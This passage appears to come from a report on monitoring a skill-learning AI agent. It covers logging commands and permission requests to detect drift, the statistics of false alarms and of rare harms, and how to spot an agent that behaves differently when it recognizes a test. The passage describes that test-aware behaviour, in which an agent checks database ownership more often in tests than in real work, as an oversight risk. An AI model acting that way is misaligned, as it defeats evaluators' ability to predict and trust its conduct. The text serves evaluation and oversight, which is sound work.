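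Besides success rates, the team should record which skills the agent retrieved in each run, which commands it ran, what it changed and whether it asked for permission. Chen and colleagues note that a sequence of these records can reveal drift even when each update looked reasonable by itself.

Some comparisons will show a significant difference by chance. If the agent's behavior doesn't change for a year, 12 independent monthly comparisons at the 5% level still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant difference. A team should repeat a surprising result on new tasks before restoring an old library, unless the suspected change could do serious harm in the meantime.

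The schedule would miss many rare failures. If an agent causes no harm in 463 tasks, its true rate of harm could still be about 0.65%. The schedule could also miss damage that appears weeks later and faults that occur only with an unusual combination of skills or a real outside system.

An agent might also recognize a test and behave differently. Kaplan found no sign that the most test-like questions had distorted his results, but he couldn't rule it out. Tests are harder to recognize when they use past requests in a realistic copy of the workplace. The team can then compare the agent's behavior in tests with its logs from real work. If the agent checks who owns a database in 95% of test deployments but only 60% of similar real ones, its test results are a poor predictor of its behavior at work, whether or not it recognized the tests.
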